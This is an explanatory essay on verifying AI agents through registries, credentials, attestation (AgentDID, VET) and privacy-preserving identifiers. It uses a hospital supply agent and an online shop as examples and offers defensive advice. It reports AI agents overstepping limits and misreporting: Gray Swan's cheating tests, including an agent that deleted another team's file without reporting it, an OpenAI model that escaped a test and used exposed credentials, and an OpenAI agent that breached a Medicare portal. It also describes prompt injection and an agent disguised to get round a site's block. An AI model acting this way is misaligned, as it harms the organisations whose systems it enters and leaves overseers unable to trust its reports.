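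If the appeal succeeds, the registry should restore the agent and mark the suspension in its history as a mistake. Otherwise the next hospital to look up MED-0417 will see "suspended, December 2026" and may well turn it away. The hospital also needs a way to order gloves while the agent is suspended, and an up-to-date list of its suppliers' phone numbers would do.

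## What a valid credential does not show

On most mornings, nobody has stolen MED-0417's key or revoked its credential. The signatures match, the status is active, and the hospital's software lets the agent in. By doing so, the hospital relies on four premises:

1. The registry entry is accurate.
2. The software listed in the entry is the software now running.
3. That software behaves as it did when somebody assessed it.
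4. If it does harm anyway, the hospital can hold a known operator to account.

The check shows only that nobody has altered the credential, that it is still in force and that the requester holds the right key. The premises need other evidence, and small doubts about them add up. If the hospital is 90% sure of each of the first three, and they are independent, it can be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³). The fourth premise covers the remaining 27% chance that at least one of them is false.

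### Whether the entry is accurate

A registry entry can be wrong because the operator declared something false, an issuer skipped a check or the facts have since changed. Even an accurate entry helps only if the right party is using the credential. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and entered at least four services without authorization, using genuine account credentials that other people had left exposed online. Proof of possession would stop most misuse of this kind, provided that the private key was not exposed too.

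The hospital can test this premise on a small scale by ringing the accountable contact, looking up the supplier in the company register and asking the laboratory directly for its test report. This takes perhaps an hour per supplier and is worth doing for any agent that can spend money.

### Testing the model before signing

Evidence for the second premise is harder to get because the hospital can't look inside the supplier's servers. Technical evidence of which software or model is running is called attestation.

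An issuer can do some of the work before it signs. In AgentDID, the blockchain system by Xu and colleagues, the agent submits signed claims about itself and the issuer tests them:

- **Owner:** the issuer confirms who controls the agent and gets that party's signed statement.
- **Model:** the issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the answer. A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. The method of embedding it stays secret, while anyone can use the detector.
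- **Tools:** the issuer sends test queries to every tool that the agent claims to have.
- **Ability:** the issuer runs standard benchmarks and records the scores.

The watermark test is a good idea, because without a test like it an issuer can label the model field only as "declared". But it works only for models with such a watermark, and it shows only which model answered on the day of the test.

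AgentDID adds two checks at the time of a request. In the first, the hospital gives the agent a small job that uses the relevant tools. In the paper's example, the agent summarises a passage, looks up the date and calculates the passage's digest. A prompt, correct answer shows that the agent is online and its tools work. In the second, both sides calculate a digest of their conversation so far. If the digests differ, the agent may have lost part of the order, perhaps after a restart. Neither check identifies the model, since many models can summarise a paragraph.

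Xu and colleagues tested agents that ran on two Qwen language models. Registering an agent took 15.4 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, split almost evenly between the credentials and the small job. It took no longer when 50 pairs of agents ran at once.

The paper's experiments measured speed and did not test whether an issuer can catch a false claim. The prototype's issuer fills in a template with the agent's identifier and signs it, and the paper reports no trial of the watermark test. The paper's security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

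### Checking each output

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) provides evidence for each output instead of testing the agent once. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent's host may be dishonest and could swap the model, change its answers or write them by hand. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money.

In VET, an agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools, the software that connects them, and a method of proof for each part. The agent's identifier is a digest of this document, so declaring a different model produces a different identifier. When the model runs on another company's servers, the main method is a Web Proof:

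1. The supplier's software opens an encrypted connection to the model company jointly with a notary, an independent server. Neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The software sends its prompt and receives the model's answer. The notary can't read either of them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which works like a sealed copy.
4. The supplier sends the hospital the booking, the notary's signature and whichever parts of the exchange it is willing to reveal. The hospital checks that they match each other and the identity document.

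The hospital would then know that the order for 40 boxes came from the model company's server and that nobody at the supplier had changed the number. But the supplier can hide its private instructions along with its API key, so the hospital can't judge those instructions.

Grigor and colleagues compare this with other methods, and the costs below are their estimates:

| Method | Best suited to | Whom the hospital has to trust | Time compared with no proof |
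|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | a model on another company's servers | the notary and the model company | about 2 to 5 times |
| Proxy in protected hardware | public data, such as prices | the hardware's maker and the data's source | about the same |
| Protected hardware that runs the model | a model on the operator's own machines | the hardware's maker | up to 1.3 times |
| Many computers repeat the work | small programs with predictable results | most of the computers' owners | one full run per computer |
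| Mathematical proof of the calculation | very small models | nobody, if the mathematics is sound | 100 to 10,000 times |

Attestation usually relies on protected hardware. The processor shields a program from the machine's owner, calculates a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The hospital can compare that digest with the one in the registry. But if the model runs elsewhere, the digest covers only the supplier's connecting software.

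The paper describes the overhead of Web Proofs as typically below three times the normal delay. That holds for a first message, which took 16% to 77% longer in the tests. The delay grows with the length of the conversation, and by the 32nd message four of the five models tested were over the threefold mark. The worst case rose from about 0.75 seconds to 5.9. A trading agent that the researchers built to attach proofs to its decisions took an average of 5.8 seconds per decision. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle for deliveries.

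VET's assumptions are more of a concern. Anyone who stole the notary's signing key could forge proofs, and VET assumes that the model company runs the model it names. The proofs also aren't guaranteed to be recent, so the hospital could receive an old one with a new order. A host can also withhold results, so a supplier could run its agent ten times and forward only the answer it liked.

### Why the right software can still do the wrong thing

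Even perfect proof that MED-0417 is running exactly the software in its entry would not show the hospital that the agent's bookings are correct. According to the same entry, the agent got 3 of its 200 test bookings wrong. Each mistake would have come with a valid proof, because the listed model and software made it. Likewise, the trading agent's proofs show that it chose a trade, but not that the trade was sensible.

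A digest is more informative about ordinary software than about a language model, because ordinary software usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. A language model's behavior depends on all the text it has processed for the task, and often on chance as well. Nobody can test it on every text it might receive.

Attestation is still useful because it can reveal that a supplier has switched to a cheaper model or that someone has tampered with the agent's answers. The hospital can also use it to check whether last month's test results apply to the agent now requesting access. If they do, the hospital still has to decide how much weight to give them.

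### Redirected agents and confused deputies

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. MED-0417 reads product lists, delivery notes and emails from hauliers. If one of these contains a sentence written to look like an instruction from the supplier, the agent may follow it. A credential doesn't protect against this kind of prompt injection, because the redirected agent still has its own key, runs the listed software and acts under a genuine mandate from the supplier's director.

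In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a related problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the case he described, a company's shared computer had a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. The compiler could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder contained the company's billing records. One user told the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

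AI agents fit this role well because they take requests in plain language from many people and try to be helpful. Suppose a haulier emails MED-0417 to ask which hospitals are running low on gloves, so that it can plan its routes. The haulier has no right to see any hospital's stock, but MED-0417 can read the stock levels of 12 hospitals and might answer. The hospital's rules wouldn't catch this, because they allow MED-0417 to read glove stocks. Limits on delegated authority help only if the agent keeps track of whose request it is serving, and the hospital can't see whether it does.

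If the hospital's own purchasing agent reads messages from MED-0417 and can also pay invoices, outside text reaches a program that can spend the hospital's money. A valid credential increases the risk if staff treat it as a reason to trust the message. The signature shows which agent sent the text, but the words may have come from any document that agent had read.

### Gray Swan's cheating tests

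An agent can also misbehave without any hostile text. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its scores is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

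The results for 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Even the lowest rate matters to a hospital whose supplier runs its agent every day. If each run has the same chance p of cheating, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of at least one case in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the best model, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. An agent that makes one booking a day for each of 12 hospitals reaches 100 runs in less than nine days.

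| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The hospital shouldn't read these figures as forecasts, because researchers write such scenarios to find out whether an agent will cheat when it can, and most glove orders offer little opportunity. An average also doesn't show which scenarios led to cheating. A score of 0.8% could mean 0.8% in every scenario, or 20% in one scenario and none in the other 24. If the hospital's work resembled that one scenario, the true rate would be 25 times the published one. Real runs aren't independent, because a flaw that appears once tends to reappear when the same situation recurs.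 Gray Swan also tested models in its own set-up, without the supplier's instructions and tools.

Other tests show how much the measured cheating rate depends on the method. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs individually. When models received no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved it. Earlier audits of similar tasks found far less. One by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, although the two percentages count different things. The strictest warning reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A supplier's choice of instructions could therefore change the rate considerably in either direction.

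The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating on small tasks as a sign of trouble when more is at stake. This is plausible, but Gray Swan's score doesn't measure that connection. The ranking is probably more reliable than the rates, and a hospital could reasonably ask why a supplier chose a model near the bottom.

### The Medicare portal breach

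The fourth premise is that someone will answer for the harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on medical spending. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards its public models usually have, to research medical spending. Before that breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

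| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
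| 23 September | the prime minister tells the public | 96 |

Accounts differ on how the agent got in. According to OpenAI's email, the model needed no private account or password. It sent commands through the page where the public requests reports, and the server ran them. The model then read parts of some internal program files and settings, listed the server's files, and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the government said the agent reached both public and non-public files.

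Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questions whether the agent had to hack anything. Archived copies of the portal's code show that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login, and the files written to the server may have been ordinary chart images. But Martin's article appeared before OpenAI's email became public, and Services Australia also confirmed a vulnerability. The guest entrance explains how the agent reached the server, but not how it made the server carry out its instructions. The agent most likely came in through the guest entrance and then exploited a flaw behind it.

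It is less clear what the agent took. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but the iTnews headline, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, contradicts the email on credentials.

### Would a registry check have stopped it?

A registry check probably would not have stopped this agent. The portal asked nobody for credentials because it existed to give statistics to the public. To bar unregistered agents, it would have had to tell agents from people, which is hard to do. Requiring a credential from every visitor might have kept this agent out, but it would also have closed a public service to most of the public.

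If the portal had checked agents and OpenAI had registered this one, the agent would have passed, because its operator was a real, well-known company and research on medical spending was a legitimate reason to visit. The flaw would still have been there. OpenAI also probably would not have registered the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in internal training and evaluation, and a company is unlikely to register every model it is still training.

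A signed request would have made attribution much faster. Martin reports that Transluce, a research lab, had to study public records to link similar activity on other websites to OpenAI. With signatures, OpenAI's name would have been in the portal's own log on 19 June. But someone would still have had to read the log, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia suspected anything before OpenAI's email.

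Registration could also have shortened the delay in giving notice if it had imposed duties on members. OpenAI took 29 days to report an incident it had already recorded. A registry rule requiring notice within three days would have cut that delay by 26 days, and an emergency contact for each member would have avoided most of the 36 hours in the inbox. Neither would have shortened the 54 days that came before.

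The breach also shows that knowing who operates an agent provides limited accountability. The operator's identity has been public since September. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner. The prime minister's department (PM&C), in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty. A hospital should therefore put its own reporting rule in the contract before anything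 goes wrong.

### What registration still does

A defender of registries could fairly reply that no security measure stops everything. A supplier that signs its requests can't easily deny them later, and one that could lose access to 12 hospitals has a good reason to supervise its agent. Fraudsters may go elsewhere if they have to prove a legal name. When something goes wrong, the ceiling in the credential limits the damage. The hospital can also revoke access, and it knows whom to call.

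Most of this is right, and it is enough to justify having a registry. The deterrent is weaker than it sounds, though, because the threat of expulsion can make people and companies more careful but can't make a model predictable. OpenAI had plenty of reputation to lose, and it says its models did things it didn't intend. The limits on harm also apply only to requests that pass through the check. The £5,000 ceiling on MED-0417's bookings doesn't protect against a flaw in the stock system that lets a visitor bypass the booking form.

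### What else the hospital needs

The first job is therefore to secure the systems. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that, after the breach, Australia ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. PM&C's review recommends having fewer old systems and fewer that face the internet. The hospital should list every system that outsiders can reach, including any that staff have forgotten about, and repair, isolate or switch off the weak ones.

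It should also accept bookings through a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The product code must be in the contract, the quantity must be a number below a set limit, and the delivery address must be one of the hospital's own. If a message needs reading, the program that reads it shouldn't also be able to pay invoices or change orders. A person or a simple rule-based program can sit between it and the program that does those things.

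A person should approve or reject some actions, however good the agent's credential is. Examples include an order for three times the usual quantity and any change to the supplier's bank details. The list of these actions should be short enough that staff still read every request.

The hospital also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Someone should count the boxes when the lorry arrives, and the hospital should pay for the number counted. Its logs should record which agent made each request and what the stock system did in response, and someone should check them when an agent's ordering pattern changes. For expensive bookings, the hospital could also ask for an output proof like VET's. The contract should set a deadline for reporting incidents and name a contact on each side who answers at weekends.

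Finally, the hospital can measure how the agent performs on the hospital's own orders, which Gray Swan's tests can't measure. At first, it could let MED-0417 only propose deliveries while staff check each one. If the first 300 proposals contain no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, as long as the orders stay similar and the supplier doesn't change the model. At one proposal a day, this would take ten months, but the agent's 12 hospitals could do it in 25 days if they shared their results.

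## What to do with agents that no trusted registry lists

Suppose the agent of a two-person company that started making wound dressings in October also contacts the stock system. Unlike MED-0417, this agent has no entry in any registry for the hospital to check. It has a key, a two-month-old web domain and a request to read stock levels and book deliveries. A fraudster could easily produce the same three things, so at first contact the hospital can't tell the company's agent from a fraudster's.

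### The case for refusing them all

The six cyber agencies' rule of denying access to any agent not in the registry has several advantages. Software can apply it at any hour, and a persuasive message can't change the result. An honest company whose agent is refused can still phone the purchasing department. Refusal also gives operators a reason to register, since few suppliers would pay for a listing if hospitals admitted unlisted agents on the same terms as listed ones.

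The stakes are lopsided too. Let p be the chance that an unlisted agent is malicious, b the benefit of admitting an honest one and L the loss from admitting a malicious one. Admitting the agent is worthwhile only if

p < b ÷ (b + L)

If a new supplier would save a hospital £500 a year and a fraudster could cost it £50,000, the hospital should admit an unlisted agent only if it puts the chance of fraud below about 1%, and it will rarely be that sure about an agent it doesn't know.

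But L, the possible loss, depends on what the hospital lets the agent do. If the hospital caps that loss at £200, the threshold rises to about 71%. So the argument supports denying unlisted agents full access, but it is a poor reason to deny them any access.

### What refusal costs

MED-0417's entry shows 14 months of service at 12 hospitals. If every hospital demands a record like that, a new agent can never build one. The established suppliers keep the business, even if the newcomer's dressings are better and cheaper.

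Refusing unlisted agents also gives the registry's operator power over competitors. The trade association's members are the companies that the newcomer hopes to undercut. An eight-month review of the newcomer's application would protect them nearly as well as a rejection.

The agent may also come back using a person's login. If somebody at the small company gives it an employee's password for the supplier portal, the hospital will see only the employee. Suppose the hospital refuses 100 unlisted agents. Its log will show the number of agents falling from 100 to zero, whether 40 of them return this way or all 100 do.

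### Five alternatives

The mildest alternative is to give unlisted agents public data only. The hospital could publish its product standards and invitations to bid, and let any program read them. This puts no burden on an honest newcomer, but the newcomer can't sell anything to the hospital that way. If the hospital limits each visitor to ten pages a minute, an attacker with 1,000 fake agents can still fetch 10,000 pages a minute. The hospital can cap the total for all unlisted visitors, but then the fake agents can use up the allowance and slow down the honest ones. It should also assume that somebody has copied everything on the public pages.

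In a restricted trial, the agent gets a small part of the access it wants for a short time. The dressings company's agent might propose one delivery at a time, worth up to £200, for staff to approve. The newcomer pays in time and in lost sales while its larger competitors book freely. The danger is that small limits add up:

total exposure = number of identities × limit for each

With 500 fake companies, an attacker could put £100,000 at risk. If the hospital runs only five trials at once, its exposure falls to £1,000, but five fake companies can then fill every place. A phone call before each trial makes this much harder, though a patient attacker can still behave well during the trial and misbehave afterwards.

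A named human sponsor is someone the hospital already trusts, such as its stock manager or an existing supplier, who vouches for the agent and takes responsibility for it. This is quick and cheap for a newcomer with contacts but unfair to one without them, and an existing supplier has little reason to sponsor a competitor. An attacker needs to fool or bribe only one sponsor, so the hospital should limit how many agents each person can vouch for. It should also forbid sponsored agents from sponsoring others. If each could bring in two more, one bad admission could lead to 2,046 further ones within ten generations.

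With a financial deposit, the newcomer hands over money that it gets back after a period of good behaviour and loses if it causes harm. Someone neutral should hold it, because a hospital that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find fault. To deter an attacker who wants money, the deposit has to satisfy

deposit > gain from cheating ÷ chance of getting caught

If each fake agent gains £200 and the hospital catches one in four, the deposit has to be more than £800 for the attacker to lose money. With exactly £800, an attacker with 100 fakes would gain £20,000 and lose £20,000. Using more identities doesn't help the attacker, so a deposit is the best of the five options against many fake agents. But the honest company would have to tie up £40,000 to approach 50 hospitals, unless they all accept one shared deposit. A deposit also does little against a wealthy attacker who is after data.

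An agent builds a reputation as the hospital raises its limits after each satisfactory delivery, so a newcomer gets only small orders for months. An attacker can have fake customers praise fake suppliers, as happened on the blockchain registries, or can deliver real dressings for a while and then send a large batch of counterfeits. The hospital can reduce both risks by counting only deliveries that it or a hospital it knows has received, and by keeping each order small compared with the total delivered so far.

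A more serious weakness of reputation is that an agent with a bad record can drop it by returning under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001 and concluded that when new names are easy to get, communities will distrust newcomers, including honest ones. An entry fee reduces the problem, and so does limiting each person to one name, but that limit requires somebody to check who each person is.

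### The hospital and the shop

The hospital might hear from only ten new suppliers a year, so it can spend an hour on each. In that time it can look up the dressings company, ring its owner and make the stock manager the agent's sponsor. The agent then gets a 90-day trial without access to stock levels. The hospital doesn't need a deposit because it holds the supplier's payment until it has counted the boxes. The stock system should refuse the agent until someone has made the call.

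If a public website that sells shoes gets 100,000 visitors a day and 1% of them are unlisted agents, spending an hour checking each agent would take 1,000 hours a day. The shop also has far less reason to check. It already shows its prices to anonymous people, a purchase comes with a payment, and every visitor it turns away could be a lost sale.

| | Hospital's stock system | Shop's public website |
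|---|---|---|
| Public data only | product standards and invitations to bid | the whole catalogue |
| Restricted trial | proposed deliveries up to £200, which staff approve | ordinary purchases, with a limit on quantity |
| Sponsor | the stock manager, after a phone call | impractical |
| Deposit | unnecessary, since the hospital pays after delivery | only for scarce goods, such as a limited edition |
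| Reputation | raises the limit after each good delivery | attached to the customer's account |

The shop should be stricter inside customers' accounts. An agent can do harm by changing a delivery address or using a saved card, so the shop might ask the customer to confirm those actions. Some resellers use thousands of accounts to buy limited editions, so the shop needs to limit purchases per payment card or address as well as per agent.

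These answers assume that the shop wants the sale. A shop may also object to agents because they change what its customers see. This objection has led to the best-known legal dispute over whether agents must identify themselves.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer and has an assistant that can shop for the user. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

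Amazon wants Perplexity's Comet agent to identify itself, and wants the right to block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba says Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba argues that Amazon can't manage security risks from an agent it can't recognise, and cites reports that hostile text on a web page could hijack Comet. Kaba also complains that Comet might not choose the best price or let customers add items to an existing delivery. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

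Perplexity takes almost the opposite position. In a post reproduced in Sneos' *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), Perplexity argues that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". It says the assistant visits a site with its user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that no company may discriminate against people for their choice of AI.

A browser can have an innocent reason to look like Chrome. Every browser sends websites a line of text with its name, and Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many sites switch off features for names they don't recognise. Chrome's own line still includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" for this reason. But if Amazon is right that a new version of Perplexity's browser got around its block within a day, compatibility wouldn't explain that.

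Amazon's comparison of Comet with delivery apps is also weaker than it looks. It fits what happened in November 2024, when Perplexity bought goods for customers through Amazon accounts it managed itself. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet uses the customer's own account on the customer's own computer, which is closer to asking a friend to do your shopping. But a hidden sentence in a product description could hijack an AI agent more easily than it could mislead a friend, so Amazon has a fair security reason to want to know which purchases come from software.

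Amazon has a commercial reason to block shopping agents like Perplexity's Comet. As "Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity" points out, vendors pay Amazon to show their products high in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. If Perplexity identified Comet's visits, Amazon would know which ones to block.

Some people need to visit sites without identifying themselves. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), submitted to the appeals court for five organisations including the Firefox maker Mozilla, describes journalists who used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer. They found that the site's price ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers who tested Airbnb with automated enquiries found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Neither test would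 work well if the software had to identify itself, because the site could treat it differently.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both of which forbid unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a district judge said the question was close but ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect.

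On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It reasoned that only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. It also reasoned that the assistant can't be what gains access, because the law applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

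The ruling does not settle whether an agent must identify itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, whom Amazon might now sue instead. The decision also depends on how Comet works. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its operator's servers and contacts the shop directly, as MED-0417 does with the hospital.

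Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software trade association supported the request and saw "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

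Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. For now, Perplexity has defeated Amazon's attempt to treat Comet's visits as hacking, and the contract claims are before the district court.

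Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent, yet Amazon could still block it. Sites can evidently recognise some disguised agents by other signs, but the agents' makers can change those signs, as Amazon says Perplexity did. A shop that refuses every agent that identifies itself should expect many rounds of disguise and detection.

### Gatekeepers

An agent refused by one shop loses access only to that shop, but an agent left out of the directory of a company such as Cloudflare may have trouble at a large share of the web. Soon after Cloudflare introduced its "signed agents" in August 2025, the essay *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* objected that developers shouldn't have to apply to one private company for recognition. The makers of early web browsers didn't need anyone's approval to visit websites.

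McSherry and colleagues warn that companies that own websites will use any power over access tools against their competitors. They cite an estimate that airlines' legal attacks on fare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. A directory's operator may be tempted to do the same if it also sells agents or does business with companies that do.

Cloudflare replies that site owners, not Cloudflare, decide which agents to admit. The signatures follow an open standard, so anyone can check them without Cloudflare. In October 2025 Cloudflare also proposed a common format for lists of agents, so that anyone could publish a list and each site could choose which lists to trust.

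An open format answers part of the criticism, because it prevents a technical monopoly and lets a small hosting company use a list from a university or a consumer group. But most site owners never change the default settings, which Cloudflare chooses. Its default block on user-directed agents on pages with advertisements probably matters more than who may publish a list. An outside body that hears appeals would help, as would public figures on how many applicants the directory rejects and how long they wait.

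### How a permanent identifier exposes the user

A registry can track an agent's behaviour more easily if the agent has one identifier for life, but websites can use the same identifier to track the agent's user.

Suppose a man's personal agent signs every request with the same key. It looks up a medicine at an online pharmacy, visits a debt adviser's website, and buys a book from a shop that has his name and address for delivery. If the three sites compare their logs, or sell them to the same data broker, the shared key can be used to link his name to the other two visits.

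Websites already recognise visitors with cookies, strings of characters that a site gives to a browser and gets back on the next visit. Each site sets its own cookie, and the user can delete it. An agent's key makes its user easier to track because it is the same on every site, and the agent loses its reputation if the user replaces it. If all of an agent company's customers shared a key, it would hide individual users, but sites couldn't single out an abusive customer.

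The usual remedy is a pairwise identifier, which is a different identifier for each site. The agent could calculate it like this:

identifier at a site = hash(secret number, site's name)

A bookshop sees the same identifier every time an agent visits, so it can remember a good customer or ban a bad one. A pharmacy sees a different identifier for the same agent, and the two sites can't match them without the agent's secret. Someone still has to confirm that the agent has only one secret, because otherwise an agent that the bookshop has banned can make up a new one and return.

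### Proving "listed and authorised" without a name

Selective disclosure lets the agent show some of the facts in a credential and hide the rest. One common method works like this:

1. The issuer writes down the facts, for example "listed: yes", "authorised to buy: yes" and the user's name. It adds a different random number to each fact and calculates a hash of each pair.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives the agent the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
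3. The agent sends the shop the signed list, but reveals only the first two facts and their random numbers.
4. The shop hashes those two facts, finds the results in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

The shop now knows that the issuer vouches for both facts, but it sees only a hash of the name. Without the random numbers, the shop could hash a million customers' names in about a second and see which one matched.

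This hides the name but doesn't prevent tracking, because the signed list looks the same at every site and so works as an identifier. The agent's public key and the credential's position in a revocation list also work as identifiers. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, each with a new key. A more advanced method is a zero-knowledge proof that the agent holds a valid signature, which doesn't reveal the signature. The same kind of proof can show that a pairwise identifier comes from the secret that the issuer approved.

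The issuer also needs enough customers for each one to stay anonymous. "Listed and authorised" reveals very little about which of 40,000 customers an agent is acting for, but if the issuer has only three, the shop can nearly guess.

An agent that uses a different identifier with each shop is hard to hold accountable. A shop that loses money to it doesn't know whom to sue, and can't warn other shops because they know the agent by other identifiers. A ban works only as long as each person has one secret. If the shop accepts 20 issuers that don't compare their records, one person can come back 20 times. It's difficult to provide both full privacy and full accountability. SpruceID offers selective disclosure and pairwise identifiers, but it also recommends that every agent have a long-lived identity tied to an organisation, so that others can hold the organisation to account.

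As a compromise, the issuer can keep the user's name and reveal it only if fraud is proven or a court orders it. The shop then depends on the issuer to cooperate, and the user depends on the issuer to keep the records safe and refuse weak requests.

The hospital has little use for any of this because its suppliers are companies, and it needs their names to pay them and to complain. For the shoe shop, it helps mostly with browsing, since a customer who wants shoes delivered has to give an address anyway.
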